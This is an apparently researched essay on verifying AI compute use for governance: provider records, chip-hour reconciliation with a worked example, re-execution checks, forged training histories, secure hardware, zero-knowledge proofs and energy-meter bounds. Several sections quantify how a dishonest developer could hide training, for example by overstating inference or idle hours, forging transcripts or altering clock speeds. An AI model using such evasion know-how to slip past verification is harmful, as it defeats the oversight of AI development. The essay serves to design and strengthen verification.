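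Better classifiers will need labelled recordings from large modern clusters, and these are scarce. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on the jobs in their clusters and released some of the data. Frontier developers have the most relevant recordings but little reason to release them with labels, and most academics don't have a large enough cluster to make their own.

Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded clusters would publish telemetry from their own training runs, inference and other computing, labelled by type, as a shared baseline for researchers everywhere. Switzerland is the suggested starting point because its Alps cluster has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and was used to train Apertus, a model with public weights and training data. The chips already produce the readings, so the extra cost would be small. Power meters and other outside sensors could be added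 later.

Operators who volunteer to publish their readings would be the ones nobody is worried about. Software also reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay an old recording. An archive of honest runs wouldn't catch such an operator, but it would show how much ordinary training runs differ, which a reconciler needs to know before calling anything suspicious. Companies might also cite voluntary publication as a reason to refuse real inspection.

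### Idle hours, hidden customers and bare metal

Even accurate records from an independent provider can mislead. AWS gives the example of a team that reserves chips for a two-week training job and finishes in four days. Counting all the reserved hours as training would overstate the training time by a factor of 3.5. The team can also share the remaining ten days with colleagues who have a different account, so one reservation can cover two unrelated jobs. The hourly lines in the records show which account used each machine, so they can be used to tell the jobs apart.

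Time recorded as "used" can include periods when a server is switched on but its chips are idle. This affects every customer who rents by the hour. Idle time makes the bill overstate the computation, so the bill still gives a valid upper limit.

A provider can identify its own customer, but if that customer resells the capacity, the developer may not appear in the provider's records at all. The American cloud rule proposed in January 2024 would have required foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers too. If a tenant leases an entire building and brings its own chips, the landlord has a lease and perhaps an electricity bill, but no record of chip-hours. It is difficult to say how much frontier training happens under such arrangements, because they conceal the developer's name.

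A provider's records also depend on who runs the server's software. Providers often manage a server through a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's own that lets them observe how busy the machine is. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server. Heim and colleagues consider chip activity, memory activity and operation counts difficult to collect in this case. If the customer supplies these readings, they are no more independent than the rest of its declaration.

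A provider would lose its best evidence about utilisation if the customer rented bare metal servers. This could matter for many large runs, because large AI jobs generally use whole servers, and bare metal is an option for any customer that has whole servers to itself. The provider would still have the reservation and the bill and would still control the network, so it could confirm the chip-hours and see which servers were communicating.

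Each provider's records also cover only its own business. If a developer spread a run over several providers, each would have correct but incomplete records of it, and someone would have to match those records.

### Developers that own their data centres

Much of the industry doesn't fit the intermediary argument's assumption that the developer and the provider are different companies. Google and Meta have their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues pointed in 2024 to OpenAI's close partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They wrote that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the biggest cloud companies or in collaboration with them.

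Contracts change quickly and these facts are now two years old, but in 2024 ownership or a close financial tie affected nearly all frontier training. This is a more serious limit than idle hours. The researchers say that companies linked in this way have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress.

A partnership between two companies still leaves invoices, but a developer that trains models in its own data center may never issue a bill. It will have logs of which jobs ran on which machines, because it needs them to manage the cluster, but it writes those logs itself. Ansari rates provider records as "currently deployable" for governance, and lists their main gaps as developers that use their own data centers and the lack of any view across providers.

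Heim and colleagues want in-house computing to follow the same rules as rented computing, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. They recommend protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and possibly licences for operators. They also suggest learning from financial regulators, who face a similar problem when a corporation runs its own bank. For partnerships, they say competition law could be used to limit the ties that make collusion most tempting.

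Requiring cloud-style records would have some value even when the company training the model also keeps the records. To hide a training run, the developer would have to falsify hourly logs for thousands of machines over several weeks, instead of one number on a form, and more employees would have to know about it. Anyone checking the declared run would still need to compare those logs with evidence the developer doesn't produce, such as a chip maker's delivery records or readings from an independent electricity meter.

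## Adding up chip-hours to find what is missing

A reconciler can use compute accounting to rule out undeclared training at a site without searching for it. If the confirmed work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden run, none took place there.

The subtraction is easy, but it is harder to work out how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken, or to confirm that the job took place at all.

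### From capacity to residual

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a government could show a rival that its own data centres aren't running a large training job.

The reconciler begins with capacity, which is the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave the building. Shavit proposes an international directory that would track each AI chip from the factory to its final owner. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample. Either way, the total covers only the chips and sites the reconciler knows about.

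Next, the operator supplies a register of what its chips did, and the reconciler subtracts the entries it can confirm. To confirm that a particular job ran, the reconciler might run part of it again. The operator can also claim that certain chips could not have taken part in a large run, whatever else they did. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the weight corrections that chips in a large training run have to exchange. Scher and Thiergart think operators could build such pods with only minor changes to existing equipment.

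Idle chips need an entry too. Baker and colleagues would count active chip-hours with electricity meters on the units that power each server, so the reconciler doesn't have to rely on the operator's claims about idle time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor attached to the AI chips, which could certify that they were idle or offline.

The hours left over are the residual. The reconciler works out the largest training run that would fit into those hours and compares it with the limit in the rules.

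### A worked example

Suppose the reconciler examines a 90-day period at a developer's data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips. The data centre's capacity over that period is 216 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. (Shavit rounds the peak to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would change the results by about 1%.) A 10²⁶ FLOP run therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about 7 million, or 3.3% of capacity.

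The developer declares one 10²⁶ FLOP training run, 110 million chip-hours of inference, and 25 million lost to idling and faults. These figures are invented for the example, and the 40% is an assumption from the middle of Epoch AI's usual range.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 216.0 | 100% |
| Declared 10²⁶ FLOP run | 70.2 | 32.5% |
| Inference | 110.0 | 50.9% |
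| Idling and faults | 25.0 | 11.6% |
| **Residual** | **10.8** | **5.0%** |

The residual is equivalent to 5,000 chips working for the whole period, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The reconciler can rule out a second 10²⁶ FLOP run, which would need another 70 million chip-hours, but not a smaller run above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

Even this assumes the other entries are exact. A 5% error in the inference and idle entries comes to 6.75 million chip-hours, almost as much as a 10²⁵ FLOP run. If the developer had overstated both by 5%, it could have hidden about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

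The same percentage error matters more in a larger cluster, because the forbidden run stays the same size. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with the same proportions, a 5% error in the inference and idle hours could hide about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of a 10²⁵ run. In a cluster of a million chips, it could hide about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for ten such runs. The reconciler would have to know the larger cluster's inference and idle hours to within about 0.5% to keep the error smaller than one 10²⁵ run.

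Residuals also accumulate. At 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours every 90 days, a developer could complete a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 19 months, so the reconciler has to carry the residual forward from one period to the next.

Pods would help most with the inference entry, which is the largest. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s can perform only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, so a pod that is really cut off from the others can't come close to 10²⁵ FLOP. If all the inference ran in pods like this, the reconciler wouldn't need to know how efficient the inference was. However, the limits might have to be strict enough to prevent inference with images or video. Scher and Thiergart also warn that changes in how developers train models could make the limits ineffective.

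### Hours or operations

The example counts chip-hours, but the legal thresholds count operations. The choice of unit affects what the reconciler can promise.

Chip-hours are easy to measure, since a working chip gives off many physical signs. But they limit hidden computation only if the reconciler knows how many hours the declared work needed. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose the declared 10²⁶ FLOP run had achieved 50% utilisation instead of 40%. It would have taken 56 million chip-hours instead of 70 million, leaving 14 million for 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training at the same efficiency, even though every step of the declared run was genuine.

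Baker and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this. One is to assume that the developer did the declared work efficiently:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

They say that developers commonly achieve about 50% utilisation in training. If the reconciler used this figure, a developer could no longer gain 14 million chip-hours by understating its efficiency. But an honest developer that ran at 40% would have 14 million chip-hours it couldn't explain, enough for two 10²⁵ FLOP runs. The researchers suggest setting the assumed utilisation at a level developers can reach in practice, and helping the less efficient ones to reach it. Under an international agreement, this could mean teaching a rival to use its chips more efficiently.

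The reconciler could instead count operations, which avoids guessing the utilisation and gives a result in the unit the law uses. But no outside meter counts operations, so the reconciler would have to estimate them from the power draw and the chip's efficiency, which varies with the number format, temperature, clock speed and type of job. More declared work also leaves more uncertainty in the energy total, though re-execution can narrow it, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows.

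Recomputation makes counting operations even harder. In the example, full recomputation would add a third to the chips' work, raising it from 10²⁶ operations to 1.33 × 10²⁶. If the developer claimed to have recomputed everything but hadn't, it could use the extra 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for something else. That is about twice as many as could be hidden in the table's residual.

Baker and colleagues would therefore limit how many operations the chips may perform for each operation the model needs. The strictest limit would ban recomputation, which would substantially reduce efficiency. Counting operations works better for inference than for training, because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation. If recomputation is banned, the reconciler can't assume that training reaches the best achievable utilisation, because developers may need recomputation to reach it.

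The remaining option is to count only the chip-hours in which the power draw or data traffic follows the pattern expected of a confirmed job. A developer that had found a faster way to do the job might then reveal this through an unexpected pattern. Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether someone could complete a job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern.

### How the designs differ

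Shavit's design samples chips, so the reconciler doesn't have to add up hours. Trusted firmware on each chip takes the weight snapshots at random moments, on average once every ten days, and records a hash of each one. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the training transcript that explains each one. They also check the chips for tampering.

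A hidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over a year, would need at least 314 H100s running at their peak rate. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, about 0.3% of them would be involved, and most of these would record a snapshot in any given month. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections would be enough, because more chips would have to take part.

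These figures apply to runs that continue to twice the legal threshold, because a snapshot from before the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. The number of inspections needed also grows with the stock of chips. With ten million chips, catching the 10²⁵ run would take about 77,000 inspections a year.

The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to know how efficiently the declared work ran. A 5% error in the inference hours wouldn't matter, because the developer would have to explain every snapshot the inspectors found. But the approach only works if the firmware is trustworthy. Shavit also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, and would have to exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to them.

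Scher and Thiergart are less committed to one technology. Their operator can use re-execution for some chips, pods for others and outside sensors for the rest, as long as the chip-hours left unverified are too few for a violation. They also observe that inspectors who are allowed to read the code on the chips can classify jobs without new equipment. Few developers or governments would welcome such inspectors, however.

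Baker and colleagues rely more on formulas and outside sensors. They subtract a job only after the reconciler has confirmed it by other means, and they try to estimate how many chip-hours or operations it can account for.

The most recent design appears in a July 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In that draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that knowing the total computation in a training run, or the split between training and inference, isn't enough to prevent covert AI development and does little to show whether a developer is complying with rules on which models it may run and for what purpose. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass.

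In that system, network taps on the links into and out of a group of servers send hashes of the traffic to the reconciler, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. Later, the reconciler picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data for inspection in a sealed room at the data centre. Undeclared work should still produce hashes that the developer can't explain, unless the developer gets data past the taps.

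Taps are easier to install for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so the taps only have to monitor the group's link to the outside. For training, the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much heavier traffic between chips. Cankaya's draft also has only two paragraphs on resource accounting, which refer to other people's unpublished work, so it doesn't yet replace the hour-counting methods.

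The four proposals aren't independent of one another. Scher and Thiergart also wrote for MIRI and drew on an early version of Baker and colleagues' work, and Cankaya thanks both Scher and Baker for comments. None of the proposals reports a trial of its complete system.

### Running parts of a job again

All four proposals would confirm declared work by repeating some of it. The developer commits to a detailed account of the job before it knows which parts the reconciler will choose to repeat.

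*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking that submitted training runs are genuine, describes one version of this. The trainer divides the run into segments of equal length. For each segment, it saves the weights and other settings at the start, the list of data used and the weights at the end. It then combines the hashes of these files in a Merkle tree and publishes a single number that commits it to all of them. After that, a random draw selects the segments to check. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the declared end weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

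The number of checks depends on how much cheating the reconciler wants to detect. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and each check is reliable, the chance of finding at least one false record in *n* random checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are false, 59 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. The reconciler would have to repeat 5.9% of the training in a run with 1,000 segments, but only 0.59% in a run with 10,000. For the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the worked example, 0.59% is about as much work as 190 H100s can do in 90 days.

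But shorter segments require more storage. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), estimate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. Ten thousand copies would take up about 8 petabytes, and the other settings needed to resume training would add to this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests saving fewer checkpoints and reconstructing the missing ones when the verifier needs them, which saves storage but adds computation to each check.

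Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

The formula also works for inference. To hide a 10²⁵ run among the 110 million declared hours of inference, the developer would have to falsify about 6.4% of those hours. If the reconciler sampled records in proportion to their chip-hours, 46 checks would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

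But a successful check shows only that the job took place, and gives little evidence of how many hours it took. A developer that produced every answer it declared, but in 10% fewer chip-hours than it claimed, would pass all 46 checks and have 11 million hours to spare. Re-execution can therefore remove invented jobs from the register, but the uncertainty about utilisation remains.

The repeated work may also differ slightly from the original even if the developer is honest. Chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which thousands of parallel calculations finish. These small differences grow over many training steps. The reconciler can allow for this with a tolerance, or the developer can force its chips to calculate in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a fixed order slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% on eight H100s. For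 inference, Cankaya has exactly reproduced the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model by simulating the original rounding in software. Cankaya describes this software as a proof of concept that still needs to become efficient.

### Forged histories

A developer might try to invent a training run that would pass these checks. Shavit builds on "proof-of-learning", a method that lets the trainer of a model prove ownership of it. The owner should have a record of the training, with intermediate weights, that a thief with only the final model would find difficult to invent. Other researchers have since forged records that pass the original test.

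A dishonest developer is a more dangerous opponent than a thief because it knows how the training went. It may also be willing to use more computation on the forgery than it used for the training. Shavit calls a method that could withstand such a developer "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves finding one as an open problem. The reconciler would have one advantage, because the developer would have to commit to its transcript without knowing the tests in advance.

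Baker and colleagues list further constraints on a forger. The reconciler could require the initial weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random. It could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data, as a real one should. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. Random ordering conflicts with forms of reinforcement learning in which the model produces new training data as it learns, because the developer can't fix that data in advance.

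Compute accounting offers some protection, because a developer that has accounted for nearly all its chip-hours has little computing power left for a forgery. The reconciler needs confirmed jobs to calculate the residual, and a small residual in turn makes it more confident that the jobs are real.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

Re-execution requires the developer's weights, data and code, which Scher and Thiergart consider a major disadvantage. They write that in a serious international rivalry, some of this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

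Shavit would run the checks on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connections. The developer would load its files, and the reconciler would learn only whether they matched the hashes and passed the tests. But both sides would have to trust the cluster's chips, which Cankaya thinks is close to impossible for rival states.

Cankaya's alternative is to put at least three small clusters in the sealed room. The developer trusts one, the reconciler trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters all receive the same data and repeat the same calculation, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. The developer receives a copy of everything that leaves, so it can see whether the reconciler has learned more than it should. Disagreements would lead to an investigation, but the draft doesn't settle how to tell a technical fault from an attempt to cheat.

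### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Secure hardware could make much of this re-execution unnecessary. The trusted execution environments in some chips can already sign a statement about the code they ran. With extensions, chips could issue signed receipts for all their work, and the reconciler could add up the receipts without seeing the underlying data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how a developer could use receipts to show that its declared jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

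Ansari judges that engineers could soon build such a system on existing commercial hardware, but that more research is needed to make it resistant to a determined adversary. Physical access is the main weakness. Shavit reports that hardware security experts generally believe someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, which is why Shavit's design still includes physical inspections. The chip's manufacturer might also collude with the developer or with its own government.

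Estimates of the time needed depend on how much hardware has to change. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need less than two years to design and test a secure processor that could sit beside existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years for new chips that meet the standard verification requires. The cost is also uncertain, and would be highest if operators had to replace chips they already owned.

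Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, would protect the developer's secrets without trusted hardware. The reconciler could check the proof on an ordinary computer without handling the weights or data, although many existing systems reveal the model's architecture.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of computation to produce. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single forward pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass covered 2,048 tokens, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the chip could normally perform in under a second. Providers aren't close to using such proofs for the inference entry either. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and rated the technique as needing more research.

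Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that current methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different approach could reduce the overhead on the training itself to between 2% and 10%. The developer would commit to its plan in advance and publish hashes of intermediate results as it trained, while network taps recorded the traffic between servers. The developer would then produce proofs only for randomly chosen steps.

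Those percentages are estimates for a model with 405 billion parameters, and they don't include the overhead of producing the proofs. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. Many frontier runs involve at least one of these, so an honest developer could still be unable to use the design.

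*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each training step ran correctly from proofs that a model has a certain property. The second kind can take less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove how well a finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. In the paper's tests, which covered only parts of the calculation, proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so the method is practical for a long run, but it gives the reconciler no evidence of how much computation the run used.

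## How much hidden computation an energy total can rule out

A reconciler with its own electricity meter can set an upper limit on hidden computation without seeing any of the developer's files. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits how many operations the site could have run. If the site used little more energy than the declared work needed, it can't have done much other work.

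No single factor converts kilowatt-hours to FLOP, because the energy used per operation varies widely. An NVIDIA A100 chip can perform from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations with one kilowatt-hour, depending on what it is doing.

### From watts to operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham divide a chip's power into two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

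The overhead is the power that the chip and its surroundings draw whether or not the chip is computing, including power for idle circuits and cooling. Each operation usually uses a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule) or less.

A chip calculates by switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1, and each switch uses energy. Larger number formats need more circuits, so a 32-bit multiplication uses more energy than an 8-bit one. Multiplying zeros uses less energy than multiplying random numbers because it switches far fewer circuits. Fetching numbers from distant memory uses more energy than fetching them from nearby memory. The energy of each switch also rises with the square of the voltage. A faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion, so it doesn't directly change the energy per operation, but it usually needs a higher voltage.

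The researchers measured the first three effects by multiplying matrices on an A100, using 60 combinations of number format, data and memory access. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

| Factor | Most expensive setting compared with cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Memory access | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed, not measured) |

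Memory access made little difference here because large matrix multiplications do a lot of arithmetic with each number they fetch, but it would probably matter more for other work. The operator controls all four factors, and a power meter doesn't measure any of them.

How a developer organises a job can also change its energy use. On a server with eight H100s, processing 4,096 images at a time instead of 512 cut the energy needed to train the same image classifier by a factor of four.

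### Estimates when nobody is cheating

Honest training runs resemble one another much more than these extremes do, and their power draw is a reasonable guide to their computation. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) compared utilisation with power draw in almost 3,000 short training runs of small language models. Each run used a single chip, and the study covered six kinds of chip.

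A straight line fitted the results for each kind of chip, with an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size (the number of text samples the chip processes in one step) reduced the error to about 1%. The 1% was calculated on the same runs used to fit the lines, so the error on new runs may be a little higher.

These are errors in predicting power from utilisation, as simulator designers need to do. A reconciler has to infer utilisation from power, and the errors are larger because so much of the power is overhead. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. The average error for that chip was 11%, or about 34 watts at the 307 watts it drew with the largest batches. That corresponds to 7.5 points of utilisation when the true figure was 28%, so an 11% error in power becomes an error of roughly 27% in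 computation.

The relationship did not hold for very small batches. With one sample at a time, the A100 drew 189 watts at only 0.4% utilisation, because it spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. The largest batches did about 70 times as much computation per second for only 62% more power. Developers avoid such small batches in large training runs, but chips often wait for memory during inference too, since a model usually generates its answers one token at a time. A reconciler therefore couldn't use a line fitted to training to calculate how much energy the declared inference should have taken.

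Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, avoid the energy conversion altogether. They work at NVIDIA and use two readings from inside the chip:

utilisation ≈ share of time the matrix circuits are active × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

In controlled tests, after a correction for matrix padding, this estimate was almost always within 2 percentage points of the true figure. It was less accurate on 608 real training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. There it differed from the utilisation reported by the training software by an average of 6.2 points, when average utilisation was only about 25%.

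Some of the disagreement came from the software. For one job on 288 chips, it reported 54% utilisation, while the chips' own readings implied 26%. The software had handled the model's design incorrectly and counted about three times as many operations as it should have. Correcting this lowered its figure to 18%. An honest developer who relied on such software could declare three times the computation it had performed. The overcount would also weaken an energy check, because the reconciler would expect the declared work to use more energy than it did.

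The chip readings help operators find waste, but like other telemetry they are weak evidence against a dishonest operator.

In two small experiments in 2026, one researcher estimated training FLOP for verification. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, and 21 training jobs with models of different sizes and shapes. The researcher calibrated an estimator on 14 of the jobs, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, although in 59% of the splits the estimate for at least one job was off by more than 10%.

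The second experiment ran 88 jobs on two linked NVIDIA V100s, chips that developers once used for frontier training. An estimator based on power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone lowered the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network that used all three signals lowered it to 10.4%.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. Each experiment used a single number format, which removed the largest source of variation in the table above. All the jobs trained on random tokens and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and the calibration and test jobs ran on the same machine. Even if the accuracy carried over to a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10% error would be 10²⁵ FLOP, as large as the EU's threshold.

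The researcher also tried to mislead the V100 estimator with unusual jobs. The strongest attack raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst single job the estimate missed 41% of the computation. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on ordinary jobs, was the easiest to mislead. One person designed both the estimator and the attacks in a limited time, so a determined developer might find stronger attacks.

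### The largest amount the reconciler can't exclude

Testing particular tricks can't show how much a cleverer operator could hide, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate an upper limit, which they call β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the energy reading, divided by the amount the chip could have done at its peak rate in the declared number format over the whole period.

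They assume, in the reconciler's favour, that the meter is accurate, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the reconciler has confirmed by other means, such as re-execution, that all the declared work took place.

The energy used over a period is then:

energy = declared operations × their average cost + hidden operations × their average cost + overhead

The reconciler knows the total energy and the number of declared operations. To avoid accusing an honest developer, it must accept any total up to the most that the declared work could have used, with the overhead at its highest. But the declared work may really have been cheap and the overhead low. The difference is spare energy that could have paid for hidden work:

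spare energy = declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) + overhead uncertainty

Dividing the spare energy by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the energy cap.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work takes up at least 40% of the period, hidden work has at most the other 60%. This gives the spare-capacity cap. The hidden work has to fit under both caps, so β is the smaller of the two:

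β = min [ (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP ÷ F) ÷ r_hidden , γ × (1 − h) ]

Here *h* is the declared work as a share of the chip's capacity, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead power, and *F* is the chip's peak rate in the declared format. The hidden work may use a faster format, and γ is the ratio of the two formats' peak rates.

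All of these count operations the chip actually performs, including recomputation. The formula also doesn't account for when the energy was used. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses patterns over time to recognise kinds of work, which is a separate problem from bounding the amount of hidden computation.

### The A100 figures

The A100's peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit, γ is 2.

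The measured energy use of the declared work ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Adding hidden work to a fixed period raised the measured energy by as little as 0.51 picojoules per added operation, less than the 0.786 for the lowest-energy combination in the earlier test. The 0.786 figure includes a share of the energy the chip uses just by being switched on, and hidden work doesn't add to that if the chip is already running.

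The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts for a cold chip to 96.2 watts for one that had just finished heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, an uncertainty of 41.2 watts.

Suppose the declared work is 131 trillion operations, or 42% of the 312 trillion the chip can perform in one second. This work could have used between 144 and 287 joules, a range of 143 joules. Uncertainty about overhead adds another 41 joules, so the reconciler can't account for 184 joules. That is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The chip could also perform 361 trillion operations in the remaining 58% of the second at its 8-bit peak rate. Dividing 361 trillion by 312 trillion gives β = 1.16.

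The table shows β at other levels of declared work.

| Declared work as a share of capacity | Energy cap | Spare-capacity cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

β can exceed 1 because it measures hidden work against the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations. The hidden operations are 8-bit, and the chip can perform twice as many of them in the same time.

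The worst case is close to ordinary practice, since large training runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation. Above 42%, the spare-capacity cap is the smaller of the two, and the reconciler could calculate it without a meter. With these figures, an energy total helps only when the declared work is fairly light.

The bound of 1.16 times the chip's capacity may be too pessimistic. It assumes that one job can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, which nobody has shown to be possible. In tests, a schedule with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity matched the energy of an honest run, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16. The bound also uses the chip's published peak rates, and would be 0.91 with the rates achieved experimentally.

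### What would lower the bound

More information about the declared work, or stronger assumptions about the hidden work, would reduce β. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the reconciler adds | What this requires | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total and number format of the declared work | The operator declares the format, and the reconciler can confirm it | 1.16 |
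| Clock speed and memory access | The operator fixes the clocks, or the reconciler gets readings it can trust | Not calculated |
| Measured energy cost of the declared work | The operator provides the code and data for re-execution | 0.34 |
| A higher minimum cost for hidden work | The hidden work resembles a tested part of a language model | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for the overhead | The chip stays warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

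The second row has no figure because the researchers couldn't vary the voltage and no method of observing the clock is ready for use. A chip could sign reports of its clock speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the speed from the chip's radio emissions. The reconciler could then use the clock speed to look up the voltage.

Re-execution lets the reconciler measure how much energy the declared work uses, so it no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. But if the reconciler doesn't know the original clock speed, it can't rule out that the operator used a different voltage in the original run, and β stays at about 1. The operator would then have handed over its code and data with almost no improvement in the energy check.

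Re-execution on another machine also leaves a small error. Three more A100s of the same model agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and the researchers allow for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They haven't measured the difference between other kinds of hardware. If it were 0.2 picojoules per operation, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The largest proportional improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, requires nothing from the operator, but it depends on what the operator is hiding. The 0.51 picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless. The researchers therefore measured an 8-bit version of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small public language model, as it processed real text. In two configurations, the layer used at least 2.53 picojoules of extra energy per operation, about five times as much. This is a more realistic estimate of the energy hidden AI work would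 use, but two configurations of one layer can't establish a minimum for all useful computation. A developer with a more efficient method could hide more than 0.071.

The last step assumes that the chip is never in its cold state, which reduces the overhead uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of β. If the reconciler could measure overhead directly with trusted equipment on site, β would fall to about 0.03.

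The reconciler could instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers aren't a practical format for training a frontier model from scratch. This would reduce the original 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 with re-execution and a known clock speed. The assumption is reasonable for the A100 but harder to defend for newer chips. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 6,144 NVIDIA GB200 chips that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

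### From one chip to a data centre

All the measurements behind β come from one model of chip and its built-in energy counter, which a reconciler wouldn't trust in practice. NVIDIA doesn't publish an accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so the 5% comes from the documentation for older chips. The clock speed stayed within 3% throughout the main energy measurements, and an operator free to change it could widen the range of energy a computation might use and make β larger.

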